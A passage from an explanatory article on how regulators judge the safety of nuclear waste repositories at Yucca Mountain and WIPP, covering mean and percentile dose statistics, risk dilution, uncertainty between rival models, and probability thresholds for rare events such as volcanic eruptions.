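Suppose there are only two dose curves. One reaches 10 mrem in year 300,000 and is zero in every other year, and the other reaches 10 mrem in year 800,000 and is zero in every other year. The average curve peaks at 5 mrem, but the average of the two peaks is 10 mrem.

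In the licence application, individual simulations reached their peak dose anywhere between year 3,250 and year 1,000,000. Rechard gives 3.8 mrem for the mean of these peaks and 2.2 mrem for their median, compared with 2.0 mrem for the peak of the mean dose. Switching from the peak of the mean to the mean of the peaks would have raised the result almost as much as switching from the median to the mean.

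Whether to use the peak of the mean curve or the mean of the peaks depends on whom the limit protects. A person lives at one time, so the risk to someone alive in year 300,000 is the average dose in that year, and the peak of the mean curve is the risk to someone alive in the worst year. The mean of the peaks estimates how high the dose will be in the worst year, whenever that comes. It isn't the risk to any one person, because the possible peaks can fall in different years, too far apart for one person to live through them all.

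Rechard also notes that the mean dose in the application was still rising when the calculation stopped at one million years. The true peak may therefore come later, and the rule would not count it.

### Why the projected dose fell

Between 2000 and 2008 the peak mean fell from 490 mrem to 2.0, a factor of 245. The choice of statistic moves the result by a factor of two or three. DOE's figures allow a rough breakdown, if one assumes that the separate factors multiply:

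| Change | Factor by which it lowers the result |
|---|---|
| Median instead of mean | 2 to 3 |
| More realistic models, 2000 to 2002 | 3.3 |
| Newer dose conversion factors | about 4 |
| Larger volume of well water | 1.5 |
| All other changes, 2002 to 2008 | about 12 |

DOE was deliberately cautious in 2000. According to Rechard, the project followed a tradition from early reactor studies, and the NRC's draft rule then called for "reasonable assurance". By November 2001 the NRC had adopted "reasonable expectation" for the period after closure and said it wanted realistic analysis. This change in the standard of proof helped to lower the projected dose.

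In the more realistic models of 2001 and 2002, Alloy 22, the nickel alloy that forms the outer layer of the waste packages, corroded more slowly, so general failure of the packages did not begin until at least 80,000 years after closure. DOE also replaced an upper bound on the solubility of neptunium with a range of values, which had a large effect because neptunium-237 caused most of the peak dose in both the 2000 and 2002 calculations.

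The water correction comes from the NRC's rule, which requires DOE to assume that local wells pump 3,000 acre-feet a year. The 2002 projection used an average of about 2,000. Mixing the same contamination into more water lowers the dose to about two-thirds of the 2002 figure.

The largest remaining reduction came between 2002 and 2008, and it is the hardest to attribute to particular changes. Rechard credits part of the long-term decline to the design of the waste package. For example, a new inner canister made the packages of spent fuel less vulnerable to earthquakes. DOE had also learned more about the rock from tunnels inside the mountain. Some changes raised the projected dose, such as including earthquake damage to the packages, which models before 2008 had left out. By then earthquakes and volcanic activity, rather than slow corrosion, caused most of the projected dose.

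DOE had an interest in a low number, so the size of the fall is a reason for some caution about the last figure. The ranges DOE reported were also too narrow to account for its own revisions. The 2002 mean, corrected for the dose factors and the water, is about 25 mrem, three times the 95th percentile in the 2008 assessment. The percentiles covered uncertainty in the inputs to one set of models but not the differences between one set of models and the next.

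The 2008 result still leaves a lot of room for error, because it would have to be too low by a factor of 50 for the mean to reach 100 mrem. That factor is roughly the size of the whole fall since 2002, before any correction.

### The NRC's rule and the staff's evaluation

The law required the NRC to match EPA's standards. In November 2008, Borchardt (2008), in *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years*, asked the NRC's commissioners to approve a final rule that compared the arithmetic mean dose with a limit of 100 mrem. NRC (2009) published the rule the following March. DOE already had the required mean because it had calculated both the mean and the median.

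The NRC made one substantial choice of its own, about the climate. EPA had let DOE represent the climate after 10,000 years by a constant flow of water through the mountain, and left the NRC to specify the flow rate. The NRC first proposed a range of 13 to 64 millimetres a year, with a mean of 32. After public comments, it widened the range to 10 to 100 millimetres and raised the mean to 37. More water generally means faster release, so the change made the test slightly harder to pass.

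In October 2014, the NRC's staff finished the part of its safety evaluation that covers the period after the repository's closure. The staff found the modelling acceptable and concluded that there was a reasonable expectation that the repository would meet the limits, including the one on the mean dose over a million years. This was the first full review of the projections by the agency that would have to rely on them.

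In January 2015, however, the staff recommended against authorising construction for reasons unrelated to dose. DOE did not have the required control of the land or the water rights, and the environmental review needed a supplement.

The staff's evaluation is not a licensing decision. A panel of administrative judges would first have had to hear several hundred objections, most of them from Nevada and many of them challenging DOE's models. DOE had tried to withdraw its application in 2010, and the NRC suspended the hearing in 2011 for lack of money. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume work with the funds it had left. Those funds were enough to complete the evaluation but not the hearing, and Congress has not funded the rest.

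### Where things stand in 2026

The application is still pending. In July 2026 the administration chose five states as candidates for storing nuclear waste (Patteson 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*). More than 95,000 metric tons of the waste have accumulated around the country. Storage is temporary, so it would still need a repository.

The 100 mrem limit and the use of the mean to judge compliance with it apply only to Yucca Mountain. A spent fuel repository in another state would come under EPA's general rule, which sets the release limits for WIPP, unless EPA replaced that rule. A presidential commission recommended in 2012 that EPA and the NRC work together on a new standard for any site. If they do, they will have to choose again which statistic to compare with the limit.

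## What does averaging over uncertain models hide?

Averaging hides how much a result depends on facts about the site that are not yet known. Two repositories can have the same average dose when further research could reverse the compliance verdict for only one of them. The peak of the average dose curve can even fall because analysts have become less sure when the highest dose will occur. The average is still the right number to compare with a limit if the aim is to limit expected harm, but it doesn't show how much to trust the result.

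### Why the average suits a single decision

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. It does not matter to the exposed person whether a probability comes from chance or ignorance.

At an imaginary site A, analysts understand the rock perfectly and know that one future in ten includes an earthquake that leads to a dose of 100 mrem a year. A second imaginary site, B, has no earthquakes, but analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that an undetected fracture runs beneath the waste, which would certainly lead to the same dose. The mean dose is 10 mrem a year at both sites. People living near either site have the same chance of the same dose, so there is no reason to set a stricter limit on expected harm at one than at the other.

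The mean also does not depend on how analysts sort uncertainties into chance and ignorance, which is partly a matter of judgement. *Characterization of stochastic uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*, a paper on the WIPP calculations, treats whether a borehole hits pressurised brine beneath the repository as chance. Where someone drills is a matter of chance, but the brine is either already there or not, so analysts could reasonably classify part of this uncertainty as ignorance. Doing so would change the individual curves but not their average.

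### What a family of curves adds

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a single number is "not a big enough concept" to communicate risk, and that even one curve is not enough. They noticed that whenever an analyst presents a risk curve, somebody asks how confident the analyst is in it. The curve already expresses a degree of confidence, so the question seems to be how confident the analyst is in that degree of confidence.

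They made it answerable by using separate words for two things. A frequency is how often something would happen if the whole venture were repeated many times. A probability is a degree of belief, which may be a belief about a frequency. In their coin example, the probability of heads on the next toss is one number, but the share of heads in the next 10,000 tosses is unknown, and forecasting it takes a whole distribution. One can calculate the single number from the distribution, but not the reverse.

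Averaging hides the difference between an ordinary coin and a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both. In 10,000 tosses, the ordinary coin gives about 5,000 heads, while the trick coin gives either none or 10,000.

Applied to risk, the method produces many possible frequency curves, each with a probability. For any level of damage, the 90th percentile curve gives a frequency, and the analysts are 90 percent confident that damage of at least that size happens no more often than that. Averaging the curves gives back the single curve. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that the curves can be reduced further, to one number, but only "at the cost of a great loss of information".

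A country builds a given repository once, so approving it resembles a bet on a single toss, and that favours the average. But EPA reconsiders WIPP every five years, and DOE does experiments in between. It then matters whether new evidence could change the answer. Here are three imaginary sites judged against WIPP's limit of 0.1 on P(R > 1):

| Site | P(R > 1) on the possible curves | Mean | What research could find |
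|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.04 on every curve | 0.04 | Nothing that changes the result |
| Y | 0.01 on half, 0.07 on half | 0.04 | A better or worse figure, but a pass either way |
| Z | 0 on 96 percent, 1 on 4 percent | 0.04 | A 4 percent chance that the site is certain to break the limit |

A regulator that saw only the means would treat the three sites alike, but one that also saw the curves would have good reason to order one more test at site Z before anyone seals the tunnels.

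*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) sorts the ways of handling uncertainty into six levels of increasing sophistication: identifying hazards, worst cases, plausible upper bounds, best estimates, a single risk curve, and a family of risk curves. For WIPP, DOE has to show EPA the family of curves, but EPA judges compliance by the single averaged curve.

WIPP's analysts built their work around separating chance from ignorance. *Risk, Uncertainty in Risk, and the EPA Release Limits* (Helton, 1993) organised a repository assessment around Kaplan and Garrick's idea of risk as a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequences. *Performance Assessment in Support of the 1996 Compliance Certification Application* (Helton, Anderson and colleagues, 1999) called the separation an important part of the assessment in DOE's first application. The separation did not affect the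 verdict in this case. According to *Summary discussion of the 1996 performance assessment* (2000), the curves fell well inside EPA's limits, so the average was not hiding a group of failing curves.

Separating random events from ignorance about the site caused more trouble at Yucca Mountain. Helton and Sallaberry (2007), in *Illustration of Sampling-Based Approaches to the Calculation of Expected Dose*, complained that the rules required an expected dose without making mathematically clear what analysts should average over. They worked through several methods with made-up doses. One method draws 100 sets of site properties, averages over the random events separately for each set, and plots the 100 resulting curves with their mean and their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Those curves differ only because of ignorance about the site's properties.

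Another method draws the date of a disruptive event in the same sample as the site properties, so that each curve shows one event on one date. Both methods estimate the same mean. But the spread of this method's curves combines the randomness of the event's timing with uncertainty about the site, so it is a mistake to read it as a measure of how well DOE understands the mountain. Helton and Sallaberry wrote that this sort of confusion had already led to misinterpretations and sometimes to outright errors.

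### How ignorance can lower the result

The NRC judges Yucca Mountain by the peak of the mean dose, not by the mean of the peaks, which was almost twice as high in DOE's licence application. Suppose that every run of an imaginary assessment has a peak of 100 mrem a year, which lasts for one period and is zero otherwise. If analysts know which period it will be, all the runs peak together and the highest mean is 100. If the peak is equally likely to fall in any of ten separate periods, only a tenth of the runs have a dose in any one of them, and the highest mean is 10. For n equally likely periods:

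peak of the mean = 100 ÷ n

| Periods in which the peak may fall | Peak of the mean (mrem/yr) | Mean of the peaks (mrem/yr) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |

With a limit of 15 mrem, the repository passes only when analysts are unsure between at least seven periods, even though the rock and the waste are the same in every row. This effect, in which more uncertainty lowers the calculated risk, is called risk dilution.

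The peak of the mean dose can never exceed the mean of the peak doses. At any date, each run's dose is at most that run's own peak, so the mean dose across runs is at most the mean of their peaks. The peak of the mean equals the mean of the peaks if all the runs peak at the same time.

Someone who lives in one of the ten periods has a one in ten chance of a dose of 100 mrem, so 10 mrem is the correct expected dose for that person. But if scientists found out which period the peak will fall in, the mean dose for that period would rise to 100 mrem and the repository would fail. This is true whichever period it turns out to be, so everyone involved can know today that the repository passes now but would fail as soon as somebody learned the date.

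This happens only because the rule uses the worst period. In period 4, for example, the mean is 10 now, and research has a one in ten chance of raising it to 100 and a nine in ten chance of cutting it to zero, so the expected mean after the research is still 10. The current mean for any fixed period doesn't indicate which way it will move, but the highest of the ten means can only go up.

The more practical worry is that analysts may overstate their ignorance. A very wide range for an uncertain input looks cautious, so a reviewer may accept it without much scrutiny. Rice and Walton (2005), in *Effect of Compliance Period on Performance Assessment Risk Metrics*, showed the effect of wide ranges with a deliberately simple model, in which a container fails, the waste escapes gradually, and ground water carries it to a person. Four inputs were uncertain: when the container fails, how fast the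 waste escapes, how fast the water moves, and how much the rock slows the waste down. Rice and Walton ran the model 4,000 times for each of many combinations of uncertainty and compliance period.

Multiplying the variance (a measure of spread) of the inputs by 7.22 moved the runs' peaks further apart in time and lowered the peak of the mean. In the 50 plotted runs, a single run with an early release entirely determined that peak, even though the mean is supposed to reflect every run.

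Dilution can come from widening an input's range as well as from timing. Suppose the evidence puts an input between 8 and 10, and the dose is 10 mrem per unit. The mean dose is 90 mrem. If an analyst widens the range to 0 to 10 to be cautious, the mean falls to 50 mrem. Widening can also raise the mean, as in Kocher's log-normal examples. The direction depends on where the added values lie, so a reviewer cannot assume that a wide range is cautious.

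WIPP's release test largely avoids the timing problem because it adds up all releases over 10,000 years, so a release in year 2,000 counts the same as one in year 7,000. Rice and Walton found cumulative release the most stable of the three measures they compared. The total still depends on the cut-off, since releases after year 10,000 are not counted. All three measures understated the risk when the compliance period was shorter than the typical time the waste took to reach people.

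### Regulators' replies

The NRC knew about risk dilution and kept the peak of the mean. Mohanty and Codell (2004), in *Ramifications of Risk Measures in Implementing Quantitative Performance Assessment*, explained that the NRC chose it because it more correctly represents the risk to an exposed individual. They explored dilution with the NRC's model of Yucca Mountain, which had 950 inputs, 330 of them sampled from ranges. For many inputs, they found that each run's peak dose showed the input's influence on the result more clearly than the dose at the time of the highest mean did. The two doses could rank the inputs differently, especially those that control when a release happens.

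In a study for the Swedish regulators, *Formulation and Presentation of Risk Assessments to Address Risk Targets*, Wilmot (2002) listed risk dilution, the shape of the input distributions and the number of runs among the factors that can change a calculated risk without any change in how the repository performs. Wilmot advised regulators to check these factors in any application and suggested that guidance on them would help.

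The guidance is in the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Regulations and General Advice Concerning the Protection of Human Health* (2009). The Swedish limit is an annual risk of one in a million for a representative person in the most exposed group, which works out at about 1.4 mrem a year. The advice accepts averages in general but warns that an average over all outcomes can give an insufficient picture of how risk falls on different generations. It describes an event, such as a major earthquake, that meets three conditions:

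- It causes doses for only a small part of the period assessed.
- If it happens, the people affected face a risk above the limit.
- That risk, multiplied by the probability that the event happens at some time in the period, is close to the limit or above it.

For such an event, the applicant should also calculate the risk to the people who live after it and suffer its greatest effect. Suppose an earthquake has a 50 percent chance of happening at some point in 100,000 years and would raise the annual risk to one in 100,000 for the next 1,000 years. The chance that a typical year falls in the aftermath is 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.005. The average annual risk is therefore 0.005 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁸, a twentieth of the limit. The product in the third condition is 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the limit. The authority weighs both results against its limit, so the low average alone does not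 decide compliance.

The Swedish advice also recommends calculating the risk separately for a few possible climates instead of averaging over them. Applicants should show that the repository meets the limit in each climate, so that a low risk in one cannot offset a high risk in another.

### A limit at the 95th percentile

Instead of averaging, a regulator could require the 95th percentile of the results to meet the limit. The repository would then pass only if analysts were at least 95 percent sure of compliance, given their models. This protects the public in case the site's unknown properties turn out to be unfavorable. One group that opposed the median for Yucca Mountain wanted such a rule. But EPA's 1985 guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations says that, for doses from an undisturbed repository, agencies "need not require that a very large percentage" of the estimates fall below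 the limit.

A 95th percentile is usually stricter than the mean, but it doesn't depend on how large the top 5 percent of results are. Of the three imaginary sites above, Z is the only one that might be certain to break the limit, yet it does best under a percentile rule because 96 percent of its curves are at zero, which makes its 95th percentile zero.

The outcome can also depend on whether analysts classify an uncertainty as chance or as ignorance. Suppose there is an 8 percent chance that brine lies under a repository, and that the probability of a release above 1 is 0.5 if it does and zero if it doesn't. Analysts who treat the brine as chance put 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 on every curve, so the 95th percentile is 0.04. Analysts who treat it as ignorance put 0.5 on 8 percent of the curves and zero on the rest, so the 95th percentile is 0.5. If the limit is 0.1, the repository passes under the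 first treatment and fails under the second, even though the analysts hold the same belief about the brine and the mean is 0.04 in both cases.

The biggest weakness of a percentile rule is that an applicant can meet it by claiming to know more than it does. Here is a log-normal distribution of doses with a median of 20 mrem and a limit of 100, where σ measures the spread as it did in Kocher's examples:

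| σ | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 30 | 88 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 62 | 236 |
| 2.0 | 20 | 148 | 537 |

A repository with an honestly estimated σ of 1.5 fails on the 95th percentile, but it passes if the applicant reports 0.9, even though the median and the rock are the same. An applicant could also pass on the mean by reporting 1.5 when the true σ is 2.0, but the 95th percentile is more sensitive to σ. Lowering σ from 1.5 to 0.9 halves the mean and cuts the 95th percentile by a factor of 2.7. Applicants can be overconfident without intending to be, as DOE's revisions of its own Yucca Mountain projections suggest.

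An applicant under a percentile limit gains by understating its uncertainty, while one under a limit on the peak of the mean can gain by overstating its uncertainty about timing. The regulator cannot detect either from the final curves, so it has to check the evidence for each input range.

### When every run has the same mistake

All these statistics summarise runs of a model. A basic error in the model affects every run, and therefore the mean, the percentiles and the whole family of curves. Suppose 300 runs give doses between 1 and 5 mrem, but the model omits a route by which water reaches the waste, and the true doses are 50 times higher. The 300 curves would still lie close together, and a reader would wrongly take that as a sign that the estimates were reliable.

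The 1995 National Academies panel feared this error most, and there was an example at the time. A consultant had criticised the models of water movement above the water table at Yucca Mountain for not properly representing water that moves through fractures in occasional bursts. Widening the models' input ranges would not have added the bursts. DOE was already evaluating alternative models.

One tempting remedy is to give each rival model a probability and average over them too. The panel called this "hard to defend" when the models are physically incompatible and the probabilities may be arbitrary. Say that one model gives a dose of 5 mrem and its rival 300, with a limit of 100. If w is the probability of the rival, then:

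mean = 5 + 295w

The repository passes if w is below about 0.32 and fails if it is above. The verdict therefore depends on w, which does not come from any measurement. For most values of w, the mean is a dose that neither model predicts.

The panel's alternatives were to treat the rival models as separate scenarios, to agree on the likelier one, or to use the more pessimistic one. Using the pessimistic model works well if the result passes, because the dispute then doesn't affect the outcome. Agreeing on the likelier model amounts to setting the weight w to 0 or 1, which is no less arbitrary than 0.3 if the experts are divided. Showing the regulator both results, with the evidence for each, at least keeps the disagreement visible.

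None of this helps with a process that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed an "other" category for such cases. Analysts would estimate its probability by using Bayes' theorem, which updates a probability on new evidence, to account for the fact that nothing of the kind has happened yet. That works reasonably well for nuclear reactors, which have run for thousands of reactor-years, but it does little for a repository. If people watched a closed repository for 30 years without a surprise, the data alone would still be compatible with one surprise every ten years on average (the chance of seeing none would be e^(−30 × 0.1), or about 0.05, the usual cut-off).

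Kaplan and Garrick also pointed out that every alternative has its own unforeseen scenarios, so incompleteness alone is not a reason to reject any one option. This is a fair reply to someone who would rather leave the waste at the surface, but it is less useful to a regulator who has to compare one repository with a fixed limit.

The panel concluded that some uncertainty would always be impossible to quantify, that only informed judgement could guard against it, and that the standard should state this. EPA had already warned in its 1985 guidance that relying on numerical predictions alone might not be appropriate. For WIPP, EPA requires DOE to document each step from the conceptual model to the computer code. Reviewers can use this record to find errors in how the model was turned into code, but not to establish that the conceptual model was right.

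Sweden's advice is the most explicit about the limits of calculated risks. Where these risks are very uncertain, it gives more weight to whether the applicant has used the best available technique. Beyond 100,000 years, it says that a strict comparison between the calculated risk and the limit "is not meaningful". The authority looks instead at the reasoning behind the calculation and other signs of how well the barriers work, such as how much radioactive material would pass through them.

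## Which rare and severe events must be counted, and how heavily?

DOE's Yucca Mountain assessment must exclude any natural event with less than one chance in 100 million of happening in a given year. Every other event counts in proportion to its probability, because the NRC judges the repository by the mean dose. The WIPP rule has an equivalent threshold, but it weighs the size of a release against its likelihood differently, by setting a maximum probability for exceeding each of two release sizes. DOE must also estimate how often people will drill at WIPP, whereas for Yucca Mountain it must assume that they drill through the waste once.

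### Two ways to drop an event

The threshold for Yucca Mountain is in section 197.36, which eCFR reproduces. Written as a power of ten, it is 10⁻⁸ a year. For probabilities this small, the chance that an event happens at some time during a period is very close to the yearly probability multiplied by the number of years:

10⁻⁸ × 10,000 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent

10⁻⁸ × 1,000,000 = 0.01, or 1 percent

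EPA sets the same threshold for WIPP as for Yucca Mountain, one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. DOE "need not" consider less likely events at WIPP, but its Yucca Mountain assessment "shall not" include them.

Analysts must also decide what counts as one event. They could divide volcanic eruptions into 100 kinds, each with a yearly probability of 10⁻⁹, and discard them all, although their combined probability is 10⁻⁷. The NRC's rule, in the copy on Chan Robles, discourages this by referring to an "event class", which covers every event with a common natural cause, such as all credible earthquakes at the site. EPA's 2005 proposal was looser and suggested that DOE might exclude earthquakes above a certain magnitude.

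The NRC set a second, higher threshold of 10⁻⁵ a year. Events with annual probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵ count towards the main dose limit, but DOE leaves them out when it assesses the effects of drilling and the protection of ground water.

DOE does not have to evaluate an event, even one likely enough to count, if leaving it out would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. This is a problem for a forecast that covers a million years, because some processes do little harm at first and a great deal later. General corrosion, the slow thinning of the waste packages over their whole surface, might not matter for 10,000 years but is a main cause of later releases, so EPA required DOE to include it. EPA also required DOE to assess earthquakes, volcanic activity and climate change over the full million years, although earthquakes and volcanic activity still have to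 pass the probability threshold.

Commenters worried about events missing from this list. One listed a nuclear chain reaction inside a waste package among the "most worrisome threats to the repository". DOE had dismissed this possibility for the first 10,000 years because a chain reaction needs water inside the package, and the packages would mostly be intact. That reason no longer applies once the packages corrode. EPA answered that an NRC study had found the effects unlikely to be significant, and that DOE put the probability of every such scenario below the threshold.

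DOE also rechecked the processes it had dropped and concluded that none would matter after 10,000 years. It found, for example, that some would cause earlier, more spread-out releases and so lower the peak dose. EPA considered letting the NRC add any process that would significantly affect the peak, but rejected the idea for fear of endless speculation. The rule therefore depends on EPA's list being complete. If someone found another process that was harmless for 10,000 years but serious after 300,000, DOE could leave it out.

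### How the mean weighs a rare event

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an event has happened by a certain year, and that it would give a person living near the repository 10,000 mrem in that year. Its contribution to the mean is:

0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 mrem a year

It adds nothing to the median, because it happens in only one of 10,000 equally likely runs.

The National Academy of Sciences' 1995 report *Yucca Mountain Standards* equates a dose of 1 mrem a year with a yearly risk of fatal cancer of about 5 in 10 million, so the event adds about that much to the person's risk that year.

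The limit applies to the mean dose to one hypothetical person in the Amargosa Valley, so it does not reflect how many people an event would affect. An eruption that spread contaminated ash over a city would add no more to the mean than one that reached a single farm, if this person received the same dose from both.

### Should the threshold have moved with the period?

EPA kept the threshold at 10⁻⁸ when it extended the period from 10,000 years to a million. Some commenters wanted to lower it by the same factor of 100, to 10⁻¹⁰, or one chance in 10 billion a year. An event at that lower threshold would still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening over the million years.

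Other commenters wanted no threshold. They argued that the mean already weights each dose by its probability, so counting extremely unlikely events could not distort the result much. They also quoted the 1995 panel's statement that "all these scenarios need to be quantified", but the panel had added that including events with very uncertain probabilities was sometimes not scientifically justified.

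The arithmetic supports the commenters' concern. An event with a probability just under the threshold might cause a dose of 10,000 mrem a year from the time it happened. By the end of the first 10,000 years, it could add at most 1 mrem to the mean, against a limit of 15 mrem. By the end of a million years, it could add almost 100 mrem, which is the whole limit for that period. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ a year, such an event could add at most 1 mrem by then.

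EPA replied in 2008 that counting events as unlikely as 10⁻¹⁰ per year would bring in pure speculation. The Earth is about 4.6 billion years old, so an event with that probability would have had less than an even chance of happening in the planet's history. The rocks at Yucca Mountain are only about 10 to 12 million years old, so analysts would have to assign probabilities to events that had left no trace there. EPA knew of no other country that examined events even as unlikely as 10⁻⁸ per year.

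This argument is strong, as simple arithmetic shows. If an event has not happened in T years of record, the record rules out yearly probabilities above about 3 ÷ T with 95 percent confidence. Ten million years without an event therefore rule out probabilities above 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is 30 times the threshold of 10⁻⁸. Ruling out probabilities above the threshold itself would take 300 million years of record, and ruling out those above 10⁻¹⁰ would take 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Analysts can estimate such low probabilities only by reasoning about causes and locations, for example by multiplying the rate of eruptions in a region by the chance that an eruption there hits the repository.

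Some of EPA's other arguments were weaker, such as its 2005 warning that a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ would bring in meteor impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs 65 million years ago. One impact in 65 million years is a rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, which is already above the threshold EPA was defending. Such impacts stay out of the assessment because the chance that one lands near the repository is far smaller.

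EPA also acknowledged that, on probability alone, one could argue for including the enormous eruptions that formed the mountain. It excluded them by directing DOE to about the last 2 million years of the geological record, and by reasoning that an eruption on that scale would end the geological stability the forecast depends on. The exclusion may be sensible, since a repository would be a minor concern after such an eruption, but it does not show that the probability of one is below 10⁻⁸.

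EPA also cited the 1995 National Academies panel for support, quoting its chapter's description of 10⁻⁸ as a level that "might be sufficiently low to constitute a negligible risk". The panel was reporting a suggestion by Crowe, a volcanologist who studied the site for DOE, and only in connection with volcanoes. EPA treated the figure as the panel's own and extended it to every kind of event.

Finally, EPA argued that a longer period would not require DOE to consider improbable combinations of events, because two rare and independent events seldom happen in the same year. But the events do not have to coincide if the damage from the first one lasts. If a strong earthquake and an eruption each have a one-in-a-million chance of happening in any year, the chance of both in the same year is one in a trillion, but the chance that both happen at some point in a million years is about 40 percent.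 Waste packages cracked by an earthquake in year 200,000 would still be cracked when an eruption came in year 600,000.

The industry's Electric Power Research Institute thought the threshold included too many events. The panel had suggested that regulators could treat the risk from 1 mrem a year as negligible, and the institute argued that many events in DOE's analysis would not reach even that level. Screening by risk (probability multiplied by dose) would also address some of the commenters' concern, because a very unlikely event with a huge dose could still be included. But DOE would then need a probability for every such event, and EPA objected mainly that nobody could supply one.

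Leaving an event out means giving it a probability of zero, which is also a guess. EPA could have kept the cut-off for the official mean and asked DOE to show separately how much the excluded events might add. The NRC could then have seen whether the cut-off affected the compliance finding.

### The volcano just above the threshold

Volcanic activity is the most important event near the threshold. The panel thought a volcanic intrusion into the repository could be catastrophic and release much of the waste directly, but that the overall risk might still be very low.

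DOE modelled two ways molten rock could release waste. In one, it rises through the repository and erupts, and the ash carries waste downwind. In the other, it stops underground but damages the packages, so that ground water can later reach the waste. DOE assumed that packages in the path of an eruption give no protection. Under that assumption an early eruption is the worst, because the waste is most radioactive then. EPA noted experiments suggesting that intact packages might survive the heat. If so, the worst time for an eruption would be later, after corrosion had weakened them.

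The probability of an eruption through the repository depends on how often volcanoes erupt in the region, how likely an eruption is to hit the repository, and how likely a hit is to release waste. Geologists count about eight eruptions near the mountain in the past 1.8 million years, a rate of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Most of the work goes into estimating where the next eruption will occur.

DOE convened a panel of experts, who finished their work in 1996. According to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability*, their mean estimate of the chance that molten rock would cut through the repository was 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or about one in 60 million. At the recent rate of eruptions, this implies that about one eruption in 260 would hit the repository.

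In 1999 an aerial magnetic survey suggested that up to a dozen unknown volcanoes might be buried nearby. The experts had already allowed for a few undiscovered volcanoes, and later analysts concluded that the new ones would raise the probability only slightly.

Other estimates differed more. In 2008, EPA cited a published range from 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶, a factor of about 1,850. Hinze, speaking for a panel that advises the NRC, told the Las Vegas Sun in 2005 that most scientifically acceptable estimates fell between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ (*Panel reiterates chances slim of volcano affecting Yucca*). Crowe later told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that he recalled DOE's figure as "three or four" in 100 million. That is about twice the one chance in 63 million given in *Understanding the potential for volcanoes at Yucca Mountain*, a fact sheet from DOE's Office of Civilian Radioactive Waste Management.

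To see how much depends on this number, imagine an eruption that would give the nearby resident 20,000 mrem a year for the next 1,000 years. In any given year, the chance that this person lives in the aftermath is 1,000 times the yearly probability:

| Yearly probability of eruption | Chance of living in the aftermath | Added to the mean (mrem/yr) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
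| 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 59,000 | 0.34 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
| 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 1.9 million | 0.01, but the rule excludes it |

If the eruption's probability is at the top of the range, the eruption alone would break the 15 mrem limit for the first 10,000 years, but if it is at the bottom, DOE would have to leave the eruption out of the assessment.

DOE's calculated doses were low enough to stay within the limits across nearly all of this range. Its highest mean dose in the first 10,000 years was about 0.25 mrem. Even if volcanoes caused all of that, raising their annual probability from 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ would multiply the dose by 59, to just under the limit of 15 mrem. The same calculation for the million-year peak of 2.0 mrem gives about 118 mrem, somewhat over the limit of 100. Both figures are upper bounds, because earthquakes caused part of the dose.

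A small change in the estimated probability can change the result abruptly at the threshold. If the estimate fell from 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, the volcanic dose would fall by about a third. If it fell a little further, to 0.9 × 10⁻⁸, the assessment would leave out the dose completely. The 1995 panel noted that recent eruptions seemed to line up with the direction of the region's faults, and that if this pattern held, the probability of a hit might drop below 10⁻⁸.

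Section 197.36 does not specify whether DOE should use the mean or the median when a probability is itself uncertain. EPA compared the mean with the threshold. The experts' uncertainty covered about a factor of 100. If that was the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a log-normal distribution, the mean would be 2.7 times the median. The median would then be about 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is below the threshold, so the volcano would have to be counted only if DOE used the mean.

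### Ten times the harm

Under a limit on the mean, a harm ten times as large but a tenth as likely counts the same as the smaller, more likely one. A 1 in 100 chance of 10,000 mrem and a 1 in 10 chance of 1,000 mrem each add 100 mrem to the mean.

The WIPP limits are steeper at their two fixed points, where a release ten times as large must be a hundred times less likely.

To compare the two approaches, suppose that a repository has only one possible release and otherwise releases nothing. Suppose also that a regulator limits the mean normalised release to 0.1, so that both rules allow the same probability for a release of just over 1. The highest probabilities they allow are:

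| Size of release (R) | Limit of 0.1 on the mean | WIPP's two limits |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Just under 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Just over 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

The WIPP limits are stricter than this mean only for releases between 10 and 100. They are more lenient between 1 and 10, because the whole hundredfold drop happens at 10, and above 100, because they set no further bound.

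An R of 10,000 would mean that practically all the plutonium had escaped. A repository with a 0.0009 chance of that would meet both WIPP limits, although its mean R would be 9. Its expected harm would be about eight times that of a repository certain to have an R of 1.1, which would fail.

A steep limit can be reasonable because a single disaster can overwhelm hospitals, empty a region and destroy trust in ways that many small accidents do not. A regulator may therefore accept somewhat more expected harm in return for fewer disasters. This argument suits a reactor accident better than a repository, where most releases would cause deaths scattered over thousands of years. EPA also had a different reason for choosing the two points, which was to separate fairly likely events from unlikely ones.

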